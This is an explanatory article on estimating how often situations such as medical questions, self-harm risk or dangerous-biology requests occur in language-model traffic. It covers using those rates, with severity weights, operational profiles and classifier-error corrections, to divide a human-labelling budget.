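# Estimating how often situations occur in deployment, and using the estimates to allocate human labels

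## What a frequency weight is and what it decides

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, pay people to judge what the models write. A contractor reads a reply, or several replies to one message, and records which is better or whether a reply is harmful. Each judgement is called a label. Developers use some labels to train the model towards replies that people prefer, and others to estimate how often it behaves badly. Each label takes a trained person's time, and users send far more kinds of message than any team can read, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose which messages to label.

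One way to allocate human labels is to estimate how often each kind of message will arrive once the model is in use, and how bad a failure on it would be. Severity is mostly a matter of judgement. Developers have to estimate frequency from usage logs, public collections of chats, studies of users and forecasts, because it is a fact about future use. Errors in the frequency estimates affect which messages get labelled, and therefore which of the model's faults people find and fix.

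### Expected harm

The calculation starts from situations. A situation is a kind of context in which the model must act, such as a request for medical advice or a user in acute distress. The situation rate is the share of traffic that belongs to it (traffic can mean messages, conversations or users, and the number changes with the choice, so a rate needs its unit). The failure rate is the probability that the model behaves badly, given that the situation has come up. Severity is the relative harm of one failure there. If every conversation belongs to exactly one situation, the expected harm per conversation is

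$$H = \sum_s r_s \times f_s \times v_s$$

where $r_s$ is the situation rate, $f_s$ the failure rate and $v_s$ the severity of situation $s$.

The number of bad replies depends on both how often a situation occurs and how often the model fails in it. Suppose reviewers find 5 dangerous replies about medicine doses in 100,000 conversations. If users asked about doses in 5,000 of those conversations, the model failed in one of every 1,000. If they asked in only 50, it failed in one of every ten, and the count is low only because few users asked. A developer who tracks only the number of bad replies can't tell these two models apart, but the second will do much more damage if dose questions become common.

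Labels affect the failure rate, but they don't change what users ask or how much harm an overdose does. With everything else fixed, cutting the failure rate in a situation by one percentage point removes $0.01 \times r_s \times v_s$ of expected harm, so the value of a given improvement is proportional to the situation's frequency times its severity. A developer who knows nothing yet about failure rates might therefore divide the labels in proportion to this product.

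A frequency weight is a number, derived from an estimate of how often a situation occurs, that determines how much the situation counts in training or in the division of labels. A developer can set these weights explicitly by listing situations, estimating a rate for each, perhaps multiplying by a severity, and dividing the budget accordingly. The weights can also be implicit in how the developer samples data. Real use has a deployment distribution, meaning the probabilities with which inputs of every kind reach the model. If the developer picks training prompts at random from logged traffic, a situation that makes up one conversation in a thousand will make up about one training prompt in a thousand and get about a thousandth of the labels. This gives the situation a weight of about 0.001 and treats all situations as equally severe, even if nobody wrote down a weight or a severity.

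### InstructGPT and the silent kind of weight

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human judgements, is a well-documented case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts and then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of a larger set of prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a labeler would prefer. In the last stage of training, the model replied to random customer prompts and the reward model scored each reply. The mix of prompts affected both what the contractors saw and what the model was trained on. Labels were scarce even for this team, which had only one contractor label most comparisons because of cost.

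Most of the prompts behind the rankings came from customers of OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside developers send text to its models. Ouyang and colleagues used only the customer traffic from the Playground, a web page where people try the models by hand. They left out everything that customers' finished products sent because informed consent was easier to get on the Playground, where an alert appeared each time a user switched to an InstructGPT model.

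The team then changed its frequencies by removing near-duplicates, which it found by looking for prompts that shared a long opening stretch of text, and by capping the number of prompts from any one source. (The main text puts the cap at 200 per user ID, but an appendix puts it at roughly 200 per organization, which would be stricter for a large company with many users.) The stated purpose was a diversity of use cases. If one customer sends 20,000 prompts for advertising copy and another sends 50 questions about contracts, advertising outweighs contracts by 400 to 1 in raw traffic and by 4 to 1 after the cap. De-duplication shrinks the advertising further if that customer reuses a template. Both steps move the count away from messages and some way towards customers, which is a defensible decision about how to weight the prompts.

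Labelers also changed the mix of prompts by writing some themselves. The team needed these to train the first model, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Some were arbitrary tasks, and others were based on uses that people had named when applying for the API's waitlist, so those prompts were a small forecast of how the API would be used. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts in the demonstration data and 6,623 of the 33,207 in the ranking data. The first figure is partly inflated, because the team built several training examples out of one written instruction. All 31,144 training prompts in the practice stage came from customers.

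In the ranking data, labelers classed 45.6% of the customer prompts as generation (write a story, write an advertisement), 12.4% as open questions, 11.2% as brainstorming, 8.4% as chat, and the rest as one of six smaller classes. These classes are kinds of task rather than situations in which a failure would be especially bad, and the team gave no such situation extra weight when choosing customer prompts.

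This worked for the team's main purpose. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The approach worked less well for rare harms, even just for measuring them. Labelers also marked outputs that contained sexual or violent content, encouraged violence or self-harm, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice, but Ouyang and colleagues found too few of these on customer prompts to yield statistically significant differences between models. The dose problem applies here too, since such outputs might be rare because the models seldom fail or because the Playground prompts seldom gave them occasion to. A low weight may also have hurt training. The models tended to go along with questions that assume something false, and the team suspected that this was partly because few training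 prompts contained false premises.

The customers were also unrepresentative of users in general. OpenAI had chosen most of them from a waitlist that began with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards the company's networks.

### Musa's operational profile

Software engineers had worked on the same allocation problem long before, with tests instead of labels. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, gave them the usual tool for it, the operational profile. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the concept to a 1987 book he published with two colleagues. He says its first purpose was to make tests realistic, so that reliability measurements would reflect how people actually use a system.

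Frequency weights are needed because any nontrivial program has far too many possible inputs to test. Musa and Ackerman (1989) pointed out in *Quantifying Software Validation* that the possible combinations outnumber those anybody can test by many orders of magnitude. They treated the inputs as random draws, with some more likely than others. A program's operational profile specifies its inputs and their relative frequencies, and testers choose test cases in proportion to those frequencies. In *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, Musa (1999) defined the profile as a complete set of functions with their probabilities of occurrence. His example is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project, whose profile has eleven operations. Forwarding a voice call that somebody answers, for a subscriber without a pager, has a probability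 of 0.18, processing a fax has 0.15, and recovering from a hardware failure has 0.000001.

*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) gives a practical reason to divide testing effort in proportion to use. If a deadline cuts testing short, the operations that people use most have already had the most testing. *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams and Musa, 2014), a teaching version of Musa's course, gives an example with two operations, A with 90% of use and B with 10%. Each contains ten faults, each fault takes an hour to find and fix, and the team has ten hours. Spending five hours on each operation leaves five faults in each, and weighting the remaining faults by use gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. Spending nine hours on A and one on B leaves one fault in A and nine in B, which reduces the weighted total to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

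Following the profile clearly beats an even split here, but that doesn't show that proportional allocation is best. If the team spends all ten hours on A, the figure falls to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. When every hour brings the same improvement, it is best to spend each hour where the weight is highest until nothing remains to fix there. Spreading the effort makes sense when returns diminish, as they usually do in real testing (the tenth fault is harder to find than the first), but even then the best split is not necessarily proportional.

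The course sets out five steps for building a profile. Engineers first identify who or what can start an operation, including types of user, external systems and the system itself. They then list the operations each one can start, working from requirements, manuals, prototypes and earlier releases. An expert on each type of user reviews the list for completeness. The engineers then determine how often each operation occurs, and finally divide each rate by the total to get a probability. Williams and Musa recommend taking the rates first from field data on an earlier release or a similar system, then from system logs, business data and the marketing department. If none of these sources provides the rates, the engineers estimate them, either by grouping the low-probability operations and giving each the same probability or by the Delphi method, in which experts revise their guesses over several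 rounds. They should also build recording into the product so that they can base the next profile on recorded data. The work takes only about half a staff hour per operation, for a list of between twenty and several hundred operations.

Much of this carries over to language models, but the list of operations carries over least well. The engineers of a telephone service know its operations because they built them. With a chat assistant, users decide what to do with it, so the developer has to invent categories of use before anyone can count them.

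Musa also saw that allocating test cases by use alone would give some important operations too few. The course divides 500 test cases among the operations of Fone Follower by probability. The most common operation gets 105, while adding a subscriber, deleting a subscriber and recovering from a hardware failure get none. Williams and Musa correct this by giving every operation at least one test case and multiplying the allocation of each critical operation by an acceleration factor. An operation is critical if its failure would have a great impact on human life, cost or the system's capability. To find the factor, engineers set a failure-intensity objective, the highest frequency of failure they will accept, for both the system and the operation, then divide the system's objective by the operation's. The objective is 100 failures per million calls for the whole system and 0.025 for hardware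 recovery, so the factor is 4,000. Hardware recovery then gets 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 test cases.

So Musa's scheme accounts for severity by setting stricter targets for more severe failures. A table of his in the slides for RIT's course *Software Process & Product Quality* lists one failure an hour as acceptable when a failure costs a dollar, but only one in a billion hours when it could kill hundreds of people. Musa also includes every critical operation in regression tests, which engineers rerun after each significant change to a system, though these tests may skip ordinary operations.

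### When use changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution used to estimate a rate and the distribution of inputs the model later receives. In an example from training, Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their customers' prompts, although public collections of language tasks favour both because automatic metrics handle them well. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of models trained on two such collections 78% and 79% of the time.

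Software engineers call this problem a change of profile. Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, expects it whenever a supplier adds services to a system or users change their behaviour. Bishop (2002) writes in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* that one of the main problems with reliability testing is that a result holds only for one particular profile. Expected harm also depends on the profile, so a model whose failure rates stay the same can become more harmful overall because users have started to ask for different things.

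### A running example

In this example, a developer has 10,000 labels to divide among four situations. The numbers below are invented, and later sections use them again. Rates are per 100,000 conversations, and severity is relative to a failure on an ordinary task, which counts as 1. The last column repeats the calculation from the column before it, except that the developer mistakenly believes dangerous biology comes up once per 100,000 conversations when it actually comes up ten times.

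| Situation | Conversations per 100,000 | Severity | Rate × severity | Labels by rate alone | Labels by rate × severity | Same, last rate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 94,890 | 1 | 94,890 | 9,489 | 733 | 2,403 |
| Medical or legal advice | 5,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 500 | 772 | 2,532 |
| Signs of acute self-harm risk | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 772 | 2,532 |
| Requests bearing on dangerous biology | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 7,723 | 2,532 |

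Allocation by rate alone, which is what random sampling from traffic amounts to, leaves dangerous biology with a single label. One label can't distinguish a model that fails half the time from one that almost never fails. Multiplying by severity turns the budget upside down, and more than three quarters of it goes to a situation that one conversation in ten thousand belongs to. (That raises a supply problem too. To find 7,723 such conversations in its logs the developer would have to search about 77 million, so many of the labels would have to go to prompts that somebody wrote for the purpose, or to several outputs for the same prompt.)

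If the estimated rate for dangerous biology is ten times too low, that situation gets about 2,530 labels instead of 7,723. If the rate is ten times too high, it gets about 9,714, which leaves 286 for everything else. Errors in severity have the same effect, because the allocation depends only on rate multiplied by severity.

Musa argued in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article published by StickyMinds, that a profile with errors in its rates is still far better than no profile. This is plausible for Fone Follower, where most test cases go to common operations whose rates are easy to observe, and estimating 0.15 when the true rate is 0.18 moves only a handful of tests. In the running example, however, the rate that most affects the allocation is also the smallest and the hardest to observe. With the tenfold error, the allocation is close to 2,500 labels for each situation,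 which a developer would get by splitting the budget evenly without estimating anything. The similarity is partly an accident of the chosen numbers, but it illustrates the risk of multiplying a poorly known rate by a large severity. Sampling by rate alone would be even worse for dangerous biology, so leaving severity out would not solve the problem.

The proportional rule is only a first version. It ignores failure rates, so a situation the model handles almost perfectly gets as many labels as an equally weighted one it handles badly. It also ignores how much the next label would help, and the two-operation example showed that the best division can be far from proportional. Better rules account for both, and for uncertainty in the weights. How often a situation occurs also depends partly on the model, since some users will choose a request because the model is likely to fail on it.

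## Deciding what to count: categories, units and coverage

In the running example, the four situations were already defined. In practice, before counting, someone has to define the situations, choose whether to count messages, conversations or users, and decide which traffic to look at. A poor choice can distort a rate more than errors in the counting itself.

### Fixed lists and discovered categories

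A developer can have experts define the categories in words first, then have people or a model sort conversations into them. The labelers for InstructGPT used a short predefined list of task classes, and OpenAI now uses much longer lists. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system for analysing chats uses five classifiers with up to 333 predefined labels each, and that the company publishes only results aggregated over 100 users.

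A fixed list of categories keeps each definition the same from month to month, so the developer can compare rates over time. Experts can also assign a severity to each defined category. But the list covers only the situations its writers thought of.

The alternative is to find the categories in the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant. The system takes a random sample of conversations and extracts "facets" from each one, which are attributes such as its language or task. Ordinary code computes the simple facets, such as the number of turns. A small, cheap model writes the others, including a summary of the user's request in at most two sentences, and is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details.

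Another model then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm groups the conversations into a chosen number of clusters, up to many thousands, by placing a centre for each cluster among the embeddings and assigning each conversation to the nearest centre. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description for the cluster.

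In the last step before analysts can browse the results, Claude arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to a parent category, and renames each parent to fit the clusters assigned to it. It repeats this process until a few dozen categories remain at the top.

Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuum without clear gaps, so cluster boundaries depend partly on how many clusters the analyst asks for, and several clusters may describe the same behaviour. A developer who wants the rate of conversations about self-harm therefore can't take it from the size of one cluster and has to find every cluster that contains such conversations.

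To test whether Clio gets proportions right, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages from 20 known categories. Clio clustered the chats and then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Because the categories were supplied, the test measures how well Clio sorts chats more than how well it discovers categories. It also included no rare categories, since they averaged nearly 1,000 chats each. On a second set of 19,488 chats about topics such as illegal drug manufacture, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which probably affected both the sorting and the quality of the test chats. The lower figure is more relevant to safety weights, which depend heavily on topics like these.

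The method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for extracting the facets. At $45 per 100,000, searching the running example's 77 million conversations for dangerous biology would cost about $35,000.

The two approaches work well in sequence. A developer can look for categories in the data, then write a fixed definition for each one worth tracking. Clio supports this too, because it can apply a yes-or-no question to every conversation. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used such a question to select conversations about American politics, then clustered only those.

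### What a minimum cluster size removes

Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, because a description of what three people asked might identify them. Rare situations produce small clusters, so this privacy measure removes the categories that matter most to a safety weight. In a sample of 100,000 conversations from the running example, ten concern dangerous biology, and a minimum cluster size of 25 would remove them. They might not even form their own cluster, since k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster and may group them with students' questions about microbiology. Either way, the published results would have no category for dangerous biology, and a developer who took that for a rate of zero would give the situation a weight of zero, however high its severity. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but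 consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) gives some idea of how much disappears. Mehta planted identifying strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations and looked for them in the cluster summaries. When the summaries quoted conversations, strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and filtering out identifying strings eliminated the leaks, but reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The lost clusters made up two fifths of the categories but had held only about 7% of the planted strings, so they covered a small part of the traffic. The experiment can't show that the minimum was necessary, because Mehta tested it only in combination with the filter, which included patterns for the planted strings. Mehta also recommends higher minimums for sensitive subjects such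 as mental health and legal advice, where failures tend to be severe.

Formal privacy guarantees can remove even more. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like Clio with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the output. Adding or removing a conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The system adds random noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters whose noisy sizes are too small.

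Between the weakest and strongest of four privacy settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Topic coverage, the share of a non-private version's topics that the system also found, fell from 0.723 to 0.078. The first tightening alone removed more than a third of the coverage but only 11% of the summaries. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which, so a developer could not correct for the loss. They mainly blame the private clustering algorithm, and a better one might lose less coverage.

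Lowering the minimum would bring some rare categories back, but recent privacy research doesn't support doing so in published results. Annamalai and colleagues found that Clio's layered protections do not guarantee users' privacy even with the current size minimum. The results also reach more people now, because Anthropic opened Clio to outside researchers in a pilot programme in August 2026. An outside audit for the pilot failed to identify any users, though Annamalai and colleagues think it assumed too weak an adversary.

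For its own safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the size minimum and restricts the results to a small number of authorised staff. That seems the better solution, because a developer can estimate the rates of rare situations from restricted runs and keep the minimum for anything it publishes. People who have only the published figures should treat a missing category as too small to report.

### How finely to divide

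Medical and legal advice had a severity of 20 in the running example, but the category includes both idle questions about how vaccines work and questions about how many tablets to take tonight. Suppose 4,000 of its 5,000 conversations are general questions with a severity of 5, and the other 1,000, with a severity of 80, are questions whose answers the user will act on immediately. The average severity is still 20, so the category keeps its 772 labels, but splitting it changes how those labels are divided between the two kinds of question.

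| Part of the category | Conversations per 100,000 | Severity | Rate × severity | Labels if drawn at random from the category | Labels after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 4,000 | 5 | 20,000 | 618 | 154 |
| Questions the user will act on immediately | 1,000 | 80 | 80,000 | 154 | 618 |

A coarse category also makes severity hard to judge. An expert who pictures a typical question would rate the category's severity at 5, giving it 205 labels, while one who pictures the dangerous questions would rate it at 80, giving it 2,508. Even a correct average can become outdated while the category's rate stays the same. If urgent questions grew from 1,000 to 2,000 of the 5,000, the average severity would rise from 20 to 35, and a developer who counted only the whole category would miss the change.

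Very fine categories contain too few examples to estimate their frequencies reliably. Suppose the developer divides the urgent questions into 50 equally common types and counts them in a sample of 10,000 conversations. The sample should contain about 100 urgent questions, but only two of each type. The standard deviation of a count is about the square root of its expected value, so it is about 10% of the expected total and 70% of the expected count for each type. By chance, around seven of the 50 types would not appear at all. Finer clusters are also more likely to fall below a minimum size. If the minimum is 50, a cluster of 100 conversations on one subject would be included, but if it were split into four clusters of 25, all four would be excluded.

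Splitting a category is worthwhile when its parts differ a lot in severity or in how often the model fails on them. If they differ in neither, the split adds noise and leaves the ideal allocation of labels unchanged.

### Messages, conversations or users

The table uses invented figures to show how much the choice of unit can change a rate. In one month, 10,000 users hold 100,000 conversations containing a million user messages, and each of the two situations occurs in 100 conversations.

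| Situation | Share of messages | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a medicine dose | 200 (0.02%) | 100 (0.1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Signs of acute self-harm risk | 3,000 (0.3%) | 100 (0.1%) | 20 (0.2%) |

People who ask about a dose do so once and leave after two messages, while users at risk of self-harm have five conversations each, with 30 messages in each conversation. Self-harm risk is 15 times as common as dose questions when counted in messages, but a fifth as common when counted in users. A developer could defend either weight by choosing the unit.

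The unit should depend on how the harm happens. One reply that gives a wrong dose can poison somebody, so every reply is a separate chance of harm and the message is the natural unit. The conversation is a better unit when the harm develops over an exchange, for example when a model goes along with a user's increasingly hopeless account of their life. Some harm builds up over weeks, as when a user withdraws from friends and relies on the model instead. Each reply may look fine on its own in such a case, so the developer has to count users and follow them over time.

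A rate per user also needs a time period. If a different 20 of the same 10,000 users showed signs of risk each month, the monthly rate would be 0.2% and the yearly rate 2.4%, while the share of conversations showing such signs could be 0.1% over either period.

The failure rate has to use the same unit as the situation rate. Suppose the model replies badly to one in a hundred messages from users at risk. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in a 30-message conversation is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or about 26%, and over a user's 150 messages it is about 78%. Real failures probably cluster, which would make both figures lower. A developer who multiplied the share of users by the 1% failure rate would greatly underestimate how many people receive a bad reply. Labelers usually judge single replies, so their labels measure failures per message. To measure harm that builds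 up over time, they have to read whole conversations or a series of them, and the same budget then buys fewer judgements.

The way a developer draws a sample can also change the unit unintentionally. For their general survey of Claude's use, Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations directly, which gives long and short ones equal weight. For their comparison of languages, they sampled the model's replies and then kept one entry per conversation, which gives long conversations more weight. In a sparse sample of the invented traffic, the second method would be about 15 times as likely to pick up a given conversation about self-harm risk as one about a dose. Both methods produce a list of conversations, and a reader couldn't tell from the percentages alone which one the analyst had used.

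### Traffic outside the count

Clio's published results cover individual users of Claude's free and Pro plans. They leave out the Team and Enterprise plans, all API customers, and organisations with which Anthropic has a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic also runs Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations, but it does not publish those results. On services that let people opt out of analysis, as Mehta recommends, or hold temporary chats that the company soon deletes, a count may miss those conversations too. People may use these options more often for sensitive subjects, in which case the count would understate how often those subjects come up.

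If a share $c$ of all traffic is in the count, the overall rate of a situation is

$$r = c \times r_{\text{in}} + (1 - c) \times r_{\text{out}}$$

where $r_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the counted traffic and $r_{\text{out}}$ the rate in the rest. Suppose consumer chats make up 60% of the traffic in the running example, and dangerous biology comes up 4 times per 100,000 there and 19 times per 100,000 elsewhere, perhaps because laboratories reach the model through software built on the API. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 19 = 10 per 100,000, as before. A developer who applied the consumer rate to everything would give the situation about 5,760 labels instead of 7,723.

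From the counted traffic alone, the developer could say only that the overall rate is at least 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 per 100,000. Every conversation in the uncounted 40% could in principle be an instance of the situation, so the data barely limit how high the rate could be. Collecting more consumer chats would make the estimate of 4 per 100,000 more precise but wouldn't narrow the range of possible overall rates. It is better to list the excluded traffic as a separate group, with its own estimate and uncertainty, than to assume that it resembles the rest.

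### Checking a published rate

Tamkin and colleagues report that web and mobile app development made up over 10% of conversations on Claude.ai. Seven questions, answered here for this figure, help to judge whether such a figure can be used as a frequency weight.

- Who defined the category? Claude grouped and named the clusters, so another run might draw the boundary elsewhere.
- Does it mix mild and severe cases? Probably, since an insecure payment page and a broken menu would both belong to it.
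- What is the unit, and how did the analysts sample it? They counted conversations and sampled them directly.
- What period does it cover? 17 to 24 October 2024, which is too old to describe use in 2026.
- Which traffic is missing? Business plans, the API and zero-retention customers are, and professional developers may well use those more than the consumer plans.
- Could a minimum size have hidden part of it? Some small clusters may have gone, but this would hardly affect a category of over 100,000 conversations.
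- How accurate was the sorting on cases like these? It was 94% on ordinary synthetic chats, but a rate for a dangerous topic would need its own test.

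## Counting rare situations in usage logs

Once a developer has defined a situation and chosen a unit, it can estimate the rate from its logs. It draws a random sample, removes identifying data, has a language model classify every item, has people check some of the classifications, corrects for the errors they find, and computes an interval. Small mistakes in these steps hardly matter for a common situation such as help with code, but when a situation comes up once in a thousand conversations, the classifier's false positives can outnumber the real cases.

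### OpenAI's mental health figures

OpenAI has estimated how often three rare situations come up in ChatGPT. The figures appeared in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Situation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
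| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

HT World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. Of those users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people belong to more than one group, so the counts can't simply be added together.

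The relative frequency of situations also depends on whether users or messages are counted. Emotional attachment is about twice as common as psychosis or mania among users, but three times as common among messages. The suicide figures for users and messages are also defined differently, because only the message figure includes implicit signs and ideation.

OpenAI called these figures initial estimates. It warned that because the conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. It also warned that later figures may not be comparable, because its definitions and methods will change. The announcement gives no sample size, uncertainty interval or error rates for the classifier.

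False positives are the main difficulty in counting rare situations. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it accepts some loss of precision (the share of flagged conversations that are real cases) to get useful recall (the share of real cases that the system flags). It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania is also one in 10,000 messages. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce the same estimate even if no user showed any such signs. OpenAI does not state whether it corrected its estimates for false positives.

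False alarms are a bigger problem in counts of users than in counts of messages. Suppose each user sends 50 messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000, independently each time. In a week, it would wrongly flag about 0.5% of users at least once, more than three times the published 0.15%. To count users reliably, a developer needs a much stricter test than one flagged message, or a second check on everyone flagged.

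OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time when judging whether the model's replies were desirable. This is evidence about how reliably people can label failures. It doesn't show how well anyone can recognise psychosis in a user's messages, and OpenAI published no agreement figure for that.

The announcement also reports that the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards in 91% of a set of over 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so scores like this one don't measure failure rates in ordinary traffic either.

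### From the logs to a flagged share

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI counts bad replies in ChatGPT's traffic. The team gives every eligible user message the same chance of selection, which produces a rate per message. Software removes account identifiers and other identifying information before the team uses the data. To estimate a rate per user, a developer would have to keep a random code for each account so it could tell which conversations came from the same person. The sample excludes business and API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

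GPT-5 Thinking then grades the last reply in each conversation, using a fixed instruction for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, it flagged 3.7 for self-harm content and 32.1 for encouraging emotional reliance. Williams and colleagues validated the grading but note that it may still be imperfect.

These numbers combine the situation rate with the failure rate. To estimate the failure rate separately, a developer should classify both the user's message and the model's reply in the same sample. Dividing 3.7 by the 50 messages per 100,000 that showed signs of suicidal thoughts in OpenAI's earlier count gives about 7%, but this is a poor estimate of the failure rate because the two counts come from different months, models and parts of the traffic, and use different definitions.

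To compare rates over time, the developer also has to keep the classifier the same. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has run daily for over a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. For one policy, the best individual language model they tested caught 18 percentage points more of the violating items than the worst. Switching between those two models would change the measured rate even if the content stayed the same.

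### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a classifier makes mistakes. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of other conversations that it leaves unflagged. To estimate both, people label a calibration set, a smaller collection of conversations that the classifier has also labelled.

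Let $r$ be the true situation rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. Real cases that the classifier catches make up $r \times Se$ of the traffic, and false alarms make up $(1-r)(1-Sp)$. The flagged share $q$ is their sum:

$$q = r \times Se + (1-r)(1-Sp) = r(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

Subtracting $1 - Sp$ from both sides and dividing by $Se + Sp - 1$ gives the true rate:

$$r = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

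Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. If the classifier flags real cases and other conversations equally often, its flags carry no information and the correction's denominator is zero.

Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, the sensitivity 90% and the specificity 99.8%. In a million conversations, the classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 real cases and 1,998 of the other 999,000. It flags 0.29% of all conversations, and only 31% of those are real cases. The correction gives (0.002898 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.001, which is the true rate.

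This works because the calculation uses the classifier's exact error rates, but a developer can only estimate them. The next table shows what happens if the developer assumes a specificity of 99.8% when it is actually slightly higher or lower.

| Actual specificity | Flagged share | Corrected estimate (true rate 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.75% | 0.340% | 0.156% |
| 99.80% | 0.290% | 0.100% |
| 99.85% | 0.240% | 0.044% |
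| 99.90% | 0.190% | −0.011% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points cuts the estimate by more than half, and an error of 0.1 makes it negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If sensitivity is really 80% and the developer assumes 90%, the estimate falls only to 0.089%.

Dobi and colleagues make the same point with an approximation. When a situation is rare, the relative error in the uncorrected figure is roughly the false positive rate divided by the true rate, minus the share of real cases that the classifier misses. The first term can grow without limit as the situation gets rarer, but the second can't exceed 100%. They therefore write their prompts to keep false positives down, as long as recall stays acceptable. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false positive rate is more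 than two thirds of the measured rate.

### How many labels the correction needs

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected estimate. With $n$ conversations that only the classifier labelled, $m_0$ calibration conversations outside the situation and $m_1$ inside it, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-r)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + r^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

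The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate. When $r$ is small, the sensitivity term almost disappears and the specificity term dominates. With a million classified conversations and 10,000 calibration labels on conversations outside the situation, the standard error is about 0.05 percentage points, so a 95% interval around an estimate of 0.1% runs from almost zero to 0.2%. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 percentage points would take about 385,000 such labels.

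Calibration sets are usually much smaller than this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether items from two reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. The calibration set had 70 similar pairs and 94 dissimilar ones, and GPT-5.4 judged 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs to be similar. This is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That range may be narrow enough for estimating how often a common situation occurs, but it is too wide for one that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

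Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the calibration labels. For this example, their rule calls for labeling roughly 49 conversations outside the situation for every one inside it. They suggest first estimating the error rates with a small pilot of perhaps ten conversations of each kind. That is too few here, because there is a 98% chance that ten conversations outside the situation would produce no false alarms.

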